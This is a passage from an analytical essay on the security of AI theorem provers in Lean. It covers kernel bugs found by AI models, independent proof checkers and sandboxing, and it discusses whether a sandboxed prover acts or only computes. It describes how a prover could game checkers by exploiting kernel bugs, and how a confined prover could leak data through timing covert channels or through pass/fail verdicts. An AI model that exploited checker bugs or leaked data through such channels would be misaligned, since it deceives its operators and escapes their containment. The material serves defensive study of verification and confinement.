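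The two kernels had unrelated bugs, and both accepted the proof. According to de Moura, nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean's kernel, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available.

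The developers released corrected versions of Lean, added the false proof to a public collection of tests for kernels, and made the kernel's rules stricter. An online version of comparator now runs nanoda by default, and the developers track changes to nanoda daily. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel. He found other bugs, which took six code changes to fix, and nanoda caught all of them.

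De Moura published another postmortem on 24 August, and the search kept turning up errors. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* describes three more ways to prove a contradiction, all of which Selsam reported after OpenAI's internal models found them. All three required deliberately constructed input, so ordinary mistakes in a proof would not have triggered them. Nanoda accepted the false proof in one case and caught both known exploits of another error. The remaining error was in Lean's runtime system, which nanoda does not use.

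Just after the Collatz case, Paulson objected that he knew of no instance in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. Nanoda has since caught several. But researchers were looking for those errors, so we can't infer from these tests how often an independent checker stops a false proof that someone is trying to pass off as real.

Independent checkers also give less protection against a search than against accidental mistakes. Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand, and their errors are unrelated. An accidental mistake then has a one-in-a-million chance of passing both. But a prover that can test candidates against both kernels can keep trying until it finds a bad proof that both accept, if one exists.

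### Kernels proved consistent

A more thorough remedy is a kernel with its own proof of correctness. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains how the bugs led him to create one, called con-leche. He first tried to build a checker that justified each of its steps in set theory as it ran. That would have made every accepted proof trustworthy without a general proof about the checker, but it was too slow, so he tried a general proof next.

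Claude models wrote con-leche in Lean and proved it consistent, with Breitner supervising closely. Every collection of theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless the set theory used in the proof is inconsistent. The proof covers both programming mistakes in the kernel and possible flaws in Lean's logic. De Moura reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads, executing 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. Soon afterwards, people used it to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

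The proof about con-leche applies to its source code, but the compiler that turns this code into an executable may have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Lean's and Rust's compilers are unlikely to share the same bug. The approach is also slightly circular, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's own proof. An error in that kernel could have let a mistake through, though the known kernel bugs require carefully constructed inputs.

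Breitner considers deliberate cheating by provers a theoretical concern so far. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. DeepSeek's small prover did repeatedly benefit from a bug in Lean's front end, but it is unclear whether it was trying to. We can't infer from either observation what more capable provers will do, especially if their training rewards success.

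### What people do in practice

In *Can Lean REPL/LeanInteract be sandboxed?*, Voss (2025) asked the Lean community how to protect a service that runs Lean code written by a language model in response to user requests. Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's developers, replied that Mathlib uses landrun for its automatic builds. Luis Scoccola was using Docker for AI agents that formalize mathematics. Docker gives a program its own file system and a restricted view of the computer, but the program normally shares the core of the host's operating system.

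A script with no access to the user's files could still use so much memory that other programs crash. Limits on memory and time reduce this risk. Axiom Math (2026) gives each worker in its online Lean service a memory cap and a time budget. Since July, a request that exceeds either has produced its own type of error, marked as not worth retrying, which also prevents an automatic retry from running the same script again.

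NanoProof's training setup runs Lean and the neural network on separate machines, which keeps stray tactics away from the network's files. But a tactic can still affect anything the Lean machine can reach, so this setup is not a sandbox. Even with a sandbox around a long-running Lean process, files left behind by one candidate can affect later ones. To prevent this, the operator would have to restore a clean copy between candidates, which takes time because Lean has to reload its libraries.

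Public benchmarks vary in how strictly they check solutions. Lean's leaderboard for AI formalization requires solutions to pass comparator. Another benchmark, presented in the Lean community's chat in February 2026, rejected scripts that contained any of 19 banned words and then listed the axioms. Johan Commelin replied that comparator was the recommended way to verify AI-generated proofs. Carneiro had shown years earlier that banning words is weak protection against code execution, using a script that avoided the obvious words.

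Buzzard's post on Xena recommends four tests for AI-generated Lean code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarizes them as checking whether the code states the claimed theorem, compiles, uses only the stated axioms, and is accepted by a second kernel. Buzzard noted in November 2026 that nobody had yet run these tests systematically on OpenAI's collection. He had no reason to expect failures, and anyone was free to run the tests.

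Artificial Wasteland applied the tests to 26 Lean files behind its own web pages. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled in the latest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. This is only one small website checking its own work, but every problem it found was outside the kernel, so adding more kernels would not have helped.

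The compilation test requires running the code, so anyone who works through OpenAI's collection needs a sandbox before they know whether the code is safe.

### The confinement problem

A script that cannot change files may still be able to reveal what is in them. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how someone could run another person's program on private data and be sure that it passed the data to nobody else. He called this the confinement problem.

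The program might leave a copy of the data in a file that its owner can read. It might also encode the data in an output that it is supposed to produce, such as the amount on a bill for its services. Or it might use what Lampson called a covert channel, which is something that nobody intended as a means of communication. For example, if the program sometimes works the processor hard and sometimes leaves it idle, another program on the same computer may detect the difference and decode a message from it.

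A confined prover could, for example, send information out through its running time. Suppose it can make each check last either one second or two, and someone outside can see how long the check took. Each check then conveys one bit, so a training round with 8,192 candidates could send about a thousand characters of plain text, even if the sandbox blocked every file and network connection.

The operator can close this channel by reporting every result after the same delay, much as Alice fixed the timing of her oracle's replies in the Arbital dialogue. But the delay has to be as long as the slowest permitted check. If most checks take one second and the limit is 15, the 8,192 checks occupy about 34 hours of processor time instead of 2.3, unless the operator can give the processors other work without revealing when each check finished. Adding random delays uses less processor time, but it only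 makes the message harder to read.

The verdict can reveal private information too. Suppose a competition server builds submissions in a sandbox that can read a secret file. A submission could contain a valid proof but be written to fail if the file's first character is a vowel. Its author would then learn from the verdict whether that character is a vowel. The server could prevent this by keeping the secret off the machine. Comparator's sandbox lets the build read the whole file system, so its users should think about what else they keep on the machine.

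A perfect sandbox around the search may also fail to protect whoever opens the result. If a prover returns a Lean script, it has returned a program whose tactics run again when someone opens the file on an unprotected laptop. Returning the exported proof term instead avoids this.

### Does a sandbox turn acting into computing?

Someone who defends the answers-only view could reply that all these difficulties concern imperfect sandboxes. With a perfect one, the argument would run:

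1. To act, a system must change something outside itself.
2. A perfect sandbox allows nothing out except the answer.
3. So a prover in a perfect sandbox does not act while it searches. It only computes.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a prover can affect things outside itself that are still inside the sandbox. A sandbox may contain files, other programs and even other provers. If we sealed off all the Claude agents in the Fermat project together with their shared platform, each agent's posts would still change what the others attempted next.

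Timing raises another difficulty. Imagine a sandbox that gives the prover a temporary copy of the project folder, to be deleted after the search. The log-file proof adds its line to the copy. If the operator decides the next day to keep the copy, the new line survives. It would be strange if that later decision changed the search from computing into acting.

By the accordion effect, later events can add descriptions to an action, but they can't make something an action. A sandbox prevents some of these descriptions, such as "deleted the operator's file", from becoming true, but it doesn't change whether the prover ran a deletion command, or why.

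The opposite claim is that a sandbox only shrinks the world that the prover acts on. A script that writes to a temporary folder inside the sandbox still changes something outside the prover.

The claim that provers act on a small world is too general. A search that tries only `rfl` and `simp` may leave every file in the sandbox unchanged. We could then say the prover acted on a small world only if we counted Lean's list of goals as that world. By that standard, a chess engine acts on the board in its memory, and the claim becomes as uninformative as the argument from heat.

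The word "only" is also misleading. The position of the sandbox's boundary can determine whether a script deletes a copy of a file or the original. When the script deletes the copy, the deletion really happens inside the sandbox. For the host, the same event can serve as a simulation, since it shows what the script would have done to the original. Whether an event is a simulation therefore depends partly on which computer or folder we are asking about.

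Premise 4 of the answers-only argument is that nothing outside the prover changes while it searches. A sandbox can make this true in the sense that matters to the host's owner, who then knows that the search has not changed the rest of the computer. But this assurance depends on the sandbox as well as the prover, so it doesn't carry over if someone moves the same prover to an unprotected laptop.

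### When a process needs a sandbox

A sandbox that blocks file deletion makes a difference only if the process inside could otherwise delete files. So if a prover's candidates need such a sandbox to run safely, they can do more than return an answer.

Whether a proving environment needs a sandbox depends on what a bad candidate proof could do without one. Comparator runs the solution's tactics in a sandbox because they can change files. The kernel checks the exported proof outside the sandbox, because checking a proof term does not run the author's code. Checking a Metamath proof needs no sandbox for the same reason.

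The mere presence of a sandbox is much weaker evidence. Comparator also builds the trusted challenge in one, although its developers believe this is unnecessary, and `lake check` sandboxes the kernel along with everything else. People often take an easy precaution because they don't know whether they need it. Buzzard sandboxed the Fermat code before he had any evidence about what it would do, and his caution reflects what Lean code can do in general rather than anything about that project.

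Even if a process really needs a sandbox, this shows only that it can affect its surroundings. Corrosive acid also needs a special container, and it has no goals. A badly written clean-up tactic may need the same sandbox as a prover that is trying to delete its operator's files. To show that a prover is an agent, or that it intends to change the host, we would need evidence about how it selects its scripts, such as whether it looks for another way out when the sandbox blocks the first.
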